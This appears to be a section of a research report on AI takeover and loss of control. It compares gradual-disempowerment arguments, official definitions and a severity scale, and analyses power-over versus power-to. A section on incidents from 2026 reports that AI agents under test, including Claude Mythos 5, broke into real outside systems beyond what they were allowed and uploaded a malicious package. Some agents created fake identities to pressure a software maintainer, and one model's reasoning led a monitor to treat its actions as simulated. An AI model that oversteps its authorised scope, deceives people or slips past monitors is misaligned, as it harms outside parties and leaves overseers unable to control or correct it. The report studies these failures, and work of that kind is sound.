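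No minister in this example has decided to disempower anyone. Elections still take place, and a government that cares about its citizens can still serve them, but a government now loses less than it used to if it fails to do so.

The best real evidence comes from "rentier states", which live largely on revenue such as oil money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such states can depend less on their citizens and use their wealth to keep elites and the military loyal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) recounts that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", after the hypothesis that countries rich in natural resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. *Position* (2026) concludes that governments should pass taxes on AI use now, before they lose the incentive to look after people. It also claims that most citizens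 of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens better illustrate how people can live fairly well with little say in government.

*Resolving the automation paradox* cites the standard counterexample, Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund which plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, so perhaps good institutions survive this kind of change if they come first, which would also support taxing AI early. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, and even the harshest oil monarchy needs human police. No state has yet been able to manage without people, so oil states are only limited evidence of how a state that could would behave.

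### Handing over the keys

People might go along with this because they benefit from handing decisions to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay that gives its author's view and not the institute's, describes two investment firms with equally good AI systems. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, and the other just follows the AI's advice. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. The essay predicts that the same will happen elsewhere, so that humans hand over control "willingly and enthusiastically". Removing the AI also gets harder. If it helps a hospital save two hundred patients a week instead of one hundred, anyone who proposes removing it is proposing to let a hundred more people die each week.

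The title is slightly misleading, though, because the essay assumes that powerful AI systems will eventually develop goals incompatible with human survival, and that they could then commandeer the infrastructure they already run. No AI has to seize the power grid, but AI systems still turn on people in the end. Carlsmith would probably call that a takeover in which people had already given away most of the power. The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require AI systems to turn on people.

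Other writers have described similar processes. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang discuss an "erosion of control" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" AI risks, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms add up. In Kasirzadeh's main scenario, as Jedlička summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations gradually weaken society until a series of events leads to an irreversible collapse.

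Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment are easy to confuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control by a critical event that triggers a catastrophe, then illustrates it with AI displacing workers until they cannot afford to live. Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, but it doesn't have to in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. Crime might be low and GDP might be growing faster than ever, so someone watching for a collapse would miss the loss of power.

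### If people own the AI systems

People and their companies currently own AI systems. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this ownership undermines the economic part of the argument. If human wages fall to nothing, all income will come from capital and go to the humans who own it. AI systems could invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, and governments could tax anything above that at more than 50%.

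One reply is that owning assets now doesn't guarantee a share of future wealth. Beren Millidge notes in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that capital mostly meant farmland before the Industrial Revolution, and that industry radically changed what counted as capital. In an interview with Rob Wiblin that 80,000 Hours released in January 2026, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, drew the same lesson from English aristocrats, who owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Davidson would say that the aristocrats had no superhuman AI to manage their money, which is a fair answer for anyone who starts out with capital and an honest AI adviser.

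Another reply is that a legal owner may have little control over what they own. Jan Kulveit's response to Davidson gives the example of Britain's tax office, which collects revenue in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how it is used. A commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown, which looks more like an ordinary takeover. The example shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that this happens peacefully.

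Property also depends on enforcement. Davidson asks why this should matter more in future, since property already depends entirely on the state. One answer is that workers who lose their savings can still earn wages, while people who live off investments and cannot find work would have no income if they lost their property.

Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep collecting some small rent forever. He imagines a small group who nominally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's economy, but contribute nothing to it and don't understand it. He thinks they would be very vulnerable. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than saying they would lose everything.

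Ownership also protects only the owners. Davidson expects a small fraction of humans to hold most of the capital, and someone with neither shares nor a job would depend on the goodwill of those people or of the state. Most of humanity would then lose a serious amount of power, but to other humans rather than to AI.

### Whether the process needs misaligned AI

Davidson objects more broadly that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans in charge. A few dozen people would control the leading AI companies and governments. If their AI systems were aligned, these people could ask where events were heading and get a truthful answer. He doesn't see why they would then compete so hard that they all lost control. He thinks there are coherent scenarios in which every human loses power despite aligned AI, but guesses that they are about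 a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Jan Kulveit responds that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. He agrees that the problem goes away if aligned AI does what humanity would want on reflection. But he thinks humans could still lose power if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes tolerably well. An AI that works for a government may serve the institution rather than any particular person. If it were loyal to the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist. If it is loyal to the state, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes.

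Davidson asks why those officials would not foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. He also objects, with some justification, that the original paper never explains concretely how such a small and powerful group would lose its power.

He then tries to write the missing story. In it, about twenty companies develop leading AI systems, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they are misaligned enough to spend more than 99% of what they produce on things that are worthless to people. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, and companies stop offering AI that gives customers unwelcome answers. Rival countries cannot agree to stop because neither will let the other's AI inspect its own. Humanity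 ends up with a tiny share of the future's resources, though nobody attacks it.

Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts it because millions of AI systems could spend years researching how to fix the misalignment while the process unfolded. They might succeed, or they might be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would be the familiar danger of AI seeking power. His scenario requires AI to stay moderately misaligned for a long time.

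The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Duvenaud, who used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested models for misalignment, thinks that in the most likely future, the world gets partway into gradual disempowerment before alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens.

### Peaceful trade and human resistance

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, accepted that humans might lose relative power but argued that this could be fine. Groups often decline in relative terms as an economy grows. The aristocracy did, but its members didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Humans could likewise live off land, businesses and investments, much as retired people do now, and trade with AI systems whose aims differ from theirs. Barnett added that AI systems may have interests that deserve consideration, so a future run by them would not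 necessarily be a loss.

Duvenaud uses the same aristocrats to make the opposite point, and believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. But he agrees with part of the objection, since he expects goods and services to become much cheaper and thinks there may be a long period in which people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. People become worse off when something basic, such as land or energy, becomes scarce again. If a family's income has risen tenfold but AI companies have bid up the price of the land and energy needed to feed it fiftyfold, the family can afford only a fifth as much food as before. The rest of society might also resent the family for using an acre of land that could support millions of virtual minds. Barnett gives good reasons to think that people could live comfortably after losing power relative to AI, but weaker reasons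 to think that they wouldn't eventually become worse off in absolute terms too.

People might also refuse to let this happen. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Davidson thinks that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that would slow the process. He expects organised resistance, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–1812 and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to diverge, which makes a uniform global decline less plausible.

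The criticism is strong, because a forecast in which billions of people lose their livelihoods and do little about it needs a good explanation. Kulveit and colleagues offer two. AI could help governments predict and prevent unrest, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind those that don't. Duvenaud adds that if 30% or 40% of people had nothing to do but protest, governments might restrict civil liberties to cope with them.

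Jedlička's examples don't settle whether resistance would work. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also mentions the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023, but strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI would weaken that leverage. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early on, when people have the most leverage, though they may also have the least reason to resist then.

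### Takeover, cause of takeover, or separate route

Gradual disempowerment can end in a takeover in the most basic sense, but not under a definition that requires a seizure. Some versions are hard to classify. Suppose that companies and governments rely on AI to operate, every system follows its instructions, and competition prevents anyone from changing course. Humans would have lost their power, but it would be odd to say that any AI system had gained it.

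Gradual disempowerment could also cause a takeover in the narrow sense, as in the MIRI essay and the future Duvenaud considers most likely. It is probably most usefully classified as a separate route to the same outcome, which may turn into a seizure along the way, partly because the evidence for it is different. A model could pass every test for lying or resisting shutdown and still put its users out of work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how complex laws have become. Duvenaud says some of his colleagues are working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, but that it is hard to define what a group of people wants and whether the group could have got it.

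*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines "situational disempowerment" among individual users, in which, for example, relying on an AI assistant distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to judgements that aren't really their own. It describes the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind as more permanent and structural. People could have no influence over their country's economy even if AI assistants never distorted their views or judgements.

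Permanence is harder to establish when AI gains power gradually than after a coup, because there is no single moment at which people lose power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. By that test, a country that has delegated nearly everything to AI has not been permanently disempowered if it could still vote to reverse this and enforce the result.

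The classification also matters for forecasts. Suppose someone gives a 4% chance of a sudden seizure, a 5% chance of a gradual handover that ends in a seizure, and a 3% chance of a gradual handover with no seizure. Their probability of takeover in the narrow sense is 9%, and their probability of gradual disempowerment is 8%. These add up to 17%, but the chance that humans lose power is 12%, because the sum counts the 5% twice.

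Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" at 70–80%, meaning that almost everything he values has been destroyed by 2100. Wiblin had asked how much of the risk came from sudden disempowerment and how much from gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud didn't divide the figure. He said his estimate would fall to perhaps 5–10% if he thought a future of flourishing competition between machines was valuable in itself.

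## What official reports and AI developers mean by loss of control

Officials and AI companies seldom write about takeover, whether sudden or gradual. They mostly write about "loss of control", which means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. That system could be anything from a single chatbot that ignores instructions for an hour to the software that runs a whole society. The term therefore covers far more than takeover, which depends on who holds power over the world.

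One practical reason for the choice is that a company can test before release whether a model hides its mistakes or resists shutdown, and a regulator can order it to do so, but no company can test whether the model will one day help to rule the world. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes a passage from the EU's AI Act that mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The code of practice that guides companies in applying the act lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks they must assess.

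The term "loss of control" also suits people who disagree about how serious the risk is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence on AI risks, some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. Both groups can endorse a chapter on "loss of control", which might be harder if it were titled "AI takeover".

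In *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says that loss of control in 2026 "isn't about robots taking over" but about a gradual erosion of human oversight. The House of Lords Library quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, using similar language about future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

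Engineers used the phrase "loss of control" long before AI researchers adopted it. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) looked for a definition it could borrow from other industries. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path. In cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data, and in the nuclear industry it can mean that a radioactive source has been lost. The paper found no definition that carried over well to AI, partly because an AI system, unlike an aircraft, might try to escape control.

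### How the official definitions differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control scenarios as those in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition instead required "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses that wording.

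The two wordings can give different answers because the older one depends on what people know at the time and the newer one on what recovery would actually take. Suppose an AI system spreads through the computers of several banks, and for a week nobody knows how to remove it, until an engineer finds a fix that takes ten minutes. That week would fit the older wording, because people had no clear path to regaining control, but not the newer one, because regaining it was neither impossible nor very costly.

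The EU's code of practice defines loss of control much more broadly, as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and doesn't require that the loss last or be hard to reverse. Stix and colleagues point out that, on a literal reading, people already lose control whenever a model cheats on a test instead of doing the task. They doubt that the drafters meant this, because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market.

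Other definitions fall between these. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) count a situation as loss of control only if human oversight fails to constrain an AI system adequately and this has "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader. It lists several kinds of behaviour, including when a system "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which might cover even minor errors, such as an AI office assistant tidying the wrong folder.

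The definitions also differ over causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its chapter on loss of control to the "active" kind, in which AI systems undermine oversight. The chapter mostly leaves out "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI too much to stay in charge, and so omits most of what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the same definition but includes gradual disempowerment as a form of "accidental" loss of control. He separates this from the "adversarial" form because the two need different responses. An automatic cut-off, like those that halt trading on a falling stock market, may be enough when no AI system is working against its users, but an adversarial system will adapt, so users need a plan for escalating.

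The safety frameworks in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks mostly describe a model's abilities and tendencies. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, summarise several of them:

- Meta's 2026 framework is about failures in the company's ability to understand and oversee its systems. Its warning signs include a model that can do AI research by itself, one that notices when it is under evaluation, and one that changes its behaviour when somebody is monitoring it.
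- Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covers misaligned models that could, in words that Stix and colleagues quote, "undermine human control".
- xAI's 2025 framework treats loss of control as one of two main categories of risk, the other being malicious use. It measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

A model could show all of these signs while its developer still had full control of it and could decide not to release it. So the frameworks describe things that might lead to a loss of control, rather than the loss itself. Anthropic is a partial exception because it also names a global takeover among the outcomes to avoid.

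This approach lets researchers look for evidence of each trait. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates 19 studies of eight such traits, including deception, self-preservation and self-copying. For each study, three raters judged whether the test measured the right trait, whether it covered all of that trait, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last question. The paper concludes that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. The studies covered models released up to mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

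### Who has lost control, and of what

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence* defines loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that the system be outside *anyone's* control. We can call the first kind local loss of control, because the people responsible for a system have lost control of it, and the second kind general loss of control, because everyone has.

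If thieves steal a model from its developer and use it to commit fraud, the loss of control is local rather than general, because the developer can no longer steer the model but the thieves can. The EU code refers to "humans" losing control without specifying which, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers this case.

A local loss of control can still be serious. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes an intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats for bomb threats. If the agency's staff could no longer correct the system, it might miss a real threat or flag thousands of innocent people. But someone else, such as the data centre's operator, could presumably still turn it off. The paper distinguishes cases like this from "general loss of control of frontier AI".

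Even a general loss of control need not be a takeover. An AI system could copy itself onto thousands of hijacked computers, fund itself through online fraud, and survive attempts by police in fifty countries to remove it. This would meet the 2026 report's definition, because the system would be outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. But governments would still rule and command their armies, and the system would have less influence on the world than a medium-sized bank.

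An AI can also take over the world without its developers losing control of it in the local sense. If the doomsday cult described earlier builds an AI that takes over as the cult wished, the cult doesn't lose control of it in that sense, at least until it kills them. Defining the danger as developers losing control of their systems excludes this case, even though it would matter greatly to everyone outside the cult.

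### A scale of severity and persistence

The official definitions cover anything from a trivial mistake to the end of humanity, so Stix and colleagues propose a three-grade scale. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, though most of the works didn't use the words "loss of control". Only 12 of the scenarios were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

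The scale has two dimensions. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. The grades, with an example of each, are:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is easy to contain | An AI coding agent wipes a company's live database after its user has told it not to change anything |
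| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually take the systems offline |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, which nobody can ever contain | Human extinction |

The first example is a real event, and the second comes from a published scenario. Of the 12 concrete scenarios, eight fall into the middle grade and four into the top one. Stix and colleagues conclude that the lowest grade, deviation, should not count as loss of control. They separate it from the middle grade with a damage threshold of about $1.4 billion, adapted from a US government risk assessment.

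They place each scenario on the graph by converting its estimated damage in dollars into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62, and the least damaging scenario plotted, at about $30 billion, scores 71. Human extinction counts as $550 trillion in damage and scores 100.

The method's weakness is that it uses the same dollar figure for severity and persistence. The paper says that the two needn't be equal, but that existing scenarios rarely contain enough detail to separate them. As a result, every scenario has the same score on both axes, and in practice the graph only measures cost. A disaster that does $100 billion of damage in an afternoon gets the same persistence score as one that does that much damage over ten years.

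The scale therefore works badly for events that are permanent but do little economic damage. The AI system on the hijacked computers is one example, and the eight billion people who live comfortably under AI rule are a more important one. If nobody can ever remove the AI systems, persistence is at its maximum, but the economy might be booming, so the estimated damage in dollars could be zero. Stix and colleagues deliberately leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. That is reasonable in a guide to emergency planning, but it means the scale doesn't show where a peaceful and permanent takeover belongs.

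Gruetzemacher's classification works better for this case because it is based on how difficult recovery would be. He notes that a permanent loss of control won't always lead to extinction or catastrophe, and could instead leave humanity completely marginalised. He also treats the line between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery as movable. For example, a physical off switch at a power station that only humans can operate might make recovery extremely costly where it would otherwise have been impossible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses another scale, which grades warning signs. At Level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work.

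### What control is

Chin and colleagues make the more basic criticism that writers on loss of control seldom explain what control is or what exactly people would lose. They mention some critics' reply that people never had control and so cannot lose it. Susan Calvin says much the same to Byerley in Asimov's story. It is hard to judge whether she is right without a definition of control.

The criticism is fair to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which defines "loss of control" with the help of the word "control". It is less fair to the EU code, which at least names three abilities: to direct a model, to modify it and to shut it down. Some writers go further. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* uses four kinds of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished in 2020:

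- Under explicit control, a system does exactly what people tell it to do. This can be dangerous, and is sometimes impossible, as with the order "Disobey me".
- Under implicit control, it interprets orders with some common sense.
- Under intention-based control, it works out what people want and does that.
- Under delegated control, it acts on what it thinks people would approve of, without waiting for orders.

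Each step makes the system less likely to cause harm by taking an order too literally, but also makes its behaviour harder to predict. These distinctions are useful for thinking about a machine, but all four are kinds of control *over an AI system*, which Chin and colleagues think is the wrong place to start. They remark that a farmer with a good harvest will still go hungry if he cannot cook. In their view, people care about whether they can get the things they want, and control over other things is only a means to that.

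They therefore define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to "reliably achieve those goals". A lottery winner didn't control the result, because nobody can reliably win without cheating. Nobody controls the sunrise either, since it happens whatever anyone does. The one who sets the goals can be a person, a company, a government or a loose group such as the world's mathematicians.

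Being in control has four requirements, which a court that wants to decide cases fairly can illustrate. The court must be able to set its goals and change them, for instance by revising its rules on what evidence to accept. It needs a working control loop, so it must be able to find out what is going on, decide what to do and then do it. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, which people who study control systems call requisite variety. And the goals of its parts must fit together. If the court promotes clerks for closing cases quickly, for example, they may close cases before anyone has read the evidence.

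AI can interfere with any of these. Chin and colleagues mention recommendation systems that change what people want, online feeds that distort what they know, and an airline's chatbot that offered a discount against company policy. They also mention courts that struggle with large amounts of fake evidence made with AI. A court without the capacity to check everything can no longer decide cases fairly, even though no AI system has gained control of it. The fakes may come from hundreds of unconnected people whose chatbots did just what they asked.

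This is how Chin and colleagues reach their main conclusion that humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it. People can also lose control of an AI system but keep control of their lives, if the system never interferes with anything they want to do. The official definitions count that as a loss of control if regaining control is hard enough, but Chin and colleagues don't have to.

### Whether the definition is too broad

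Under this definition, a court also loses control when a flu epidemic closes it and stops it from deciding cases, and a farmer loses control when a crop fails in a drought. Chin and colleagues would accept this, since they say that loss of control has long existed, that it comes in degrees, and that one should always specify who has lost control and at what level. For example, an airline that gives one passenger an unplanned discount has lost a little control at a low level, but the company as a whole is fine.

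That answer is consistent, but it leaves the definition too broad to trigger emergency powers or serve as a category in a regulation, unless somebody adds a threshold like the ones Stix and colleagues use. If "loss of control" covers both an airline discount and the end of human government, a minister who hears that a loss of control has occurred has learned almost nothing. The minister would still need to know who had lost control, at what level, how badly and for how long.

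The definition works better when it is applied to humanity and to large goals, such as choosing laws or correcting a serious mistake. It then describes something close to disempowerment, and it gives a more detailed answer than most definitions do about the eight billion comfortable people. If AI systems deliver dinner whatever anyone does, people don't control whether they get dinner. People who order what they like and reliably get it do control their dinner, but they may control little else.

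The word "attainable" might make the definition too narrow for the largest loss of control, even though the definition is too broad for small events. Once AI systems have made it impossible for people to change a law, changing it is no longer an attainable goal, so failing to change it might not count as a lack of control. People who had learned to want only what the machines allowed could appear to be fully in control. Chin and colleagues partly address this by counting the loss of the ability to set goals in some area of life as a partial loss of control. This covers people who once had the ability, but it is less clear whether it covers their grandchildren, who never had it and may never think of wanting it.

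### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models attacked real outside targets during testing, providing a real case to which the definitions could be applied. On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and had given them open internet access with some safety filters off. Some of the agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and had created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it.

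Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another, the model stopped its attack once it realised that its surroundings were real.

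Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation, but it later changed its view. Its researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with increasingly strong hints that the target was real, and the model generally continued until the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about harm. AISI also treated its own incident as an alignment failure. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines why Mythos 5 pursued an attack that nobody had authorized.

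Whether these were losses of control depends on the definition:

| Definition | Met? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, read literally | Yes | The testers could not reliably direct the models |
| EU code, as Stix and colleagues read it | No | The impact was far too small for a systemic risk |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Probably | The models acted beyond the scope their operators intended |
| Somani and colleagues | Partly | Oversight failed, but the known consequences were limited |
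| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly |
| Scale of Stix and colleagues | Deviation only | The known harm was limited and people could contain it |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, at a low level | The testers failed to keep the tests contained, and the owners of the targets failed to keep intruders out |

In the terms used above, these were all local losses of control, not general ones. If a forecaster had predicted in 2025 that people would lose control of an AI system by the end of 2026, they could claim to have been right under the EU code's wording but would have been wrong under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

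Shutdown is the hardest part to classify. Neither organisation describes anyone trying to stop a model and failing. But one of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January, and the company found it only in August, while collecting records to share with outside investigators. Until then, nobody could have shut the model down in response, because nobody knew there was a reason to. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring tools, which reads a model's written reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's other new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Barrett and colleagues, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warn that control often weakens in this way long before anything goes visibly wrong, because people take the absence of accidents as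 proof that their safeguards work.

The incidents also make one part of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* look dated. The report, published in February, stated that AI agents could not yet work by themselves for long enough to cause a loss of control. Anthropic's runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. That is still far less than the months or years a takeover might need, but the runs involved real systems outside the laboratory, and the 19 earlier studies lacked evidence of that kind.

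None of this was a takeover under any definition in this report. The models got into a few outside systems and gained no power over governments, armies or economies. In Anthropic's four incidents, each model worked alone, kept to its assigned exercise, and did not try to hide what it had done. The agents in AISI's test did deceive people, which is more worrying, but they did it to get a piece of code approved. In both cases people found out afterwards and could change the tests and the safeguards. In a simulated version of one test, Anthropic's newer models still behaved badly in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

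The incidents are also weak evidence about power-seeking. The models acquired passwords and access because these helped with a task, which is how instrumental convergence is supposed to work. But the task was to break into a computer, so getting some passwords and access was part of the assignment. Stronger evidence would be a model breaking into someone's computer to complete an unrelated task, such as preparing a tax return.

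## Whether AI gaining power means humans losing it

If AI systems became very powerful, humanity could keep one kind of power and lose another. Similarly, when an AI system copies somebody's password, it gains access to the account, and the owner can still log in but can no longer keep the system out. Most definitions of takeover, however, assume that humans would lose power as AI systems gained it.

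Bales gives the main philosophical treatment of this step. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power, and that they won't care about human flourishing. He then asks whether humans would lose power as a result, and mostly leaves aside whether that would be bad.

### Power-over and power-to

Power-over is the ability to make other people do things they otherwise wouldn't. It doesn't always take anything away from them. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who sets the team's training and decides who plays where. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the position to improve their skills and further their careers. It would be odd to say the coach disempowers them.

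Power-to is the ability to get things done. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer might gain a lot of it, because the cure could make the researcher rich. The patients gain some too, since healthy people can do more than sick ones. Nobody has to lose any power for this to happen.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people:

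- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** People lose much of their ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships.
- **Disenfranchisement:** Humanity loses the influence it would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales mostly leaves open what makes power-over illegitimate. He thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder can use that power against people's interests, or without any regard for those interests.

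The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that having such power is enough for domination, even if the holder never uses it. Sparrow (2024), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this idea to AI and concludes that even a benevolent superintelligence would make people unfree, much as a pet is unfree even with a kind owner. Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad. The two disagree mainly about how bad the situation would be, and much less about who would hold the power. Bales thinks his assumptions would lead fairly easily to domination in Pettit's sense, so he concentrates on active domination, in which AI systems actually use their power over people.

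Each form of disempowerment can occur without at least one of the others. The eight billion people under AI rule live comfortably but have no influence over civilisation, so they are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats a permanent version of this as a separate endpoint from extinction and the collapse of civilisation. If AI systems bought up the world's farmland and caused a famine, they would incapacitate people without giving anyone an order. If a human dictator ruled the world through obedient AI systems, nearly everyone would lose their say, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still decide civilisation's direction.

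### Why the simple argument fails

The quickest route from AI power to human disempowerment goes like this:

1. AI systems will gain power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
3. So others will lose power, and humans will probably be among them.

The "probably" is there because, as Bales notes, the losers could in principle be animals or aliens.

The argument uses "power" in two senses. People expect AI systems to seek power mainly because of instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any aim. That idea is about power-to, which one party can gain without another losing it, as the cure for cancer shows. The second premise is true only of power-over, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

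Strictly speaking, the second premise isn't true of all power-over either. Bales sometimes writes as if it were, but his own example of a basketball coach contradicts this. Domination, however, always has a loser, because it requires someone to be dominated.

The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. AI systems with a lot of power-to might also want power over people, or they might harm people while getting and using power-to.

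### When AI systems would want to control people

An AI system might want power over people because they could work for it, or because they could get in its way by switching it off or building a rival.

This wouldn't necessarily be domination, because an AI system could become rich and hire people. Allen mentions a view that power over someone is domination unless the holder uses it for that person's benefit. By that standard, the AI employer dominates its staff because it hires them for its own purposes, though the same seems true of many human employers. On another view, the AI doesn't dominate its staff if they actually benefit. Bales prefers the first, stricter view, but adds that the harm of domination then has to be weighed against the benefits.

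For people to be incapacitated or disenfranchised as well, the systems would probably need what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods and at large scales. An AI system that must advise, within the next minute, on whether to buy a particular share has very little use for control of civilisation. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, can always use more human labour and has a reason to prevent even slight human interference. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such goals.

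Narrow goals don't make AI systems perfectly safe. Many systems that each took a little could together leave people without what they need. And if seizing control were easy enough, systems with narrow goals might agree to seize it together and use it to serve all their goals.

The systems would also need to be strong enough to overpower people, but not so strong that they can do all the work better themselves and have nothing to fear from humans. Systems that strong would have no reason to control people. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone.

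If AI improves gradually, it should pass through this zone. But the zone might not exist, because any system that could overpower humanity might already be able to manage without people. Disempowerment could also be temporary, if a system controlled people while it needed or feared them and later left them alone. An AI with uneven abilities is perhaps the most likely to fall in the zone. For example, it might be able to break into any computer but still need people to repair power stations.

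### Force or trade

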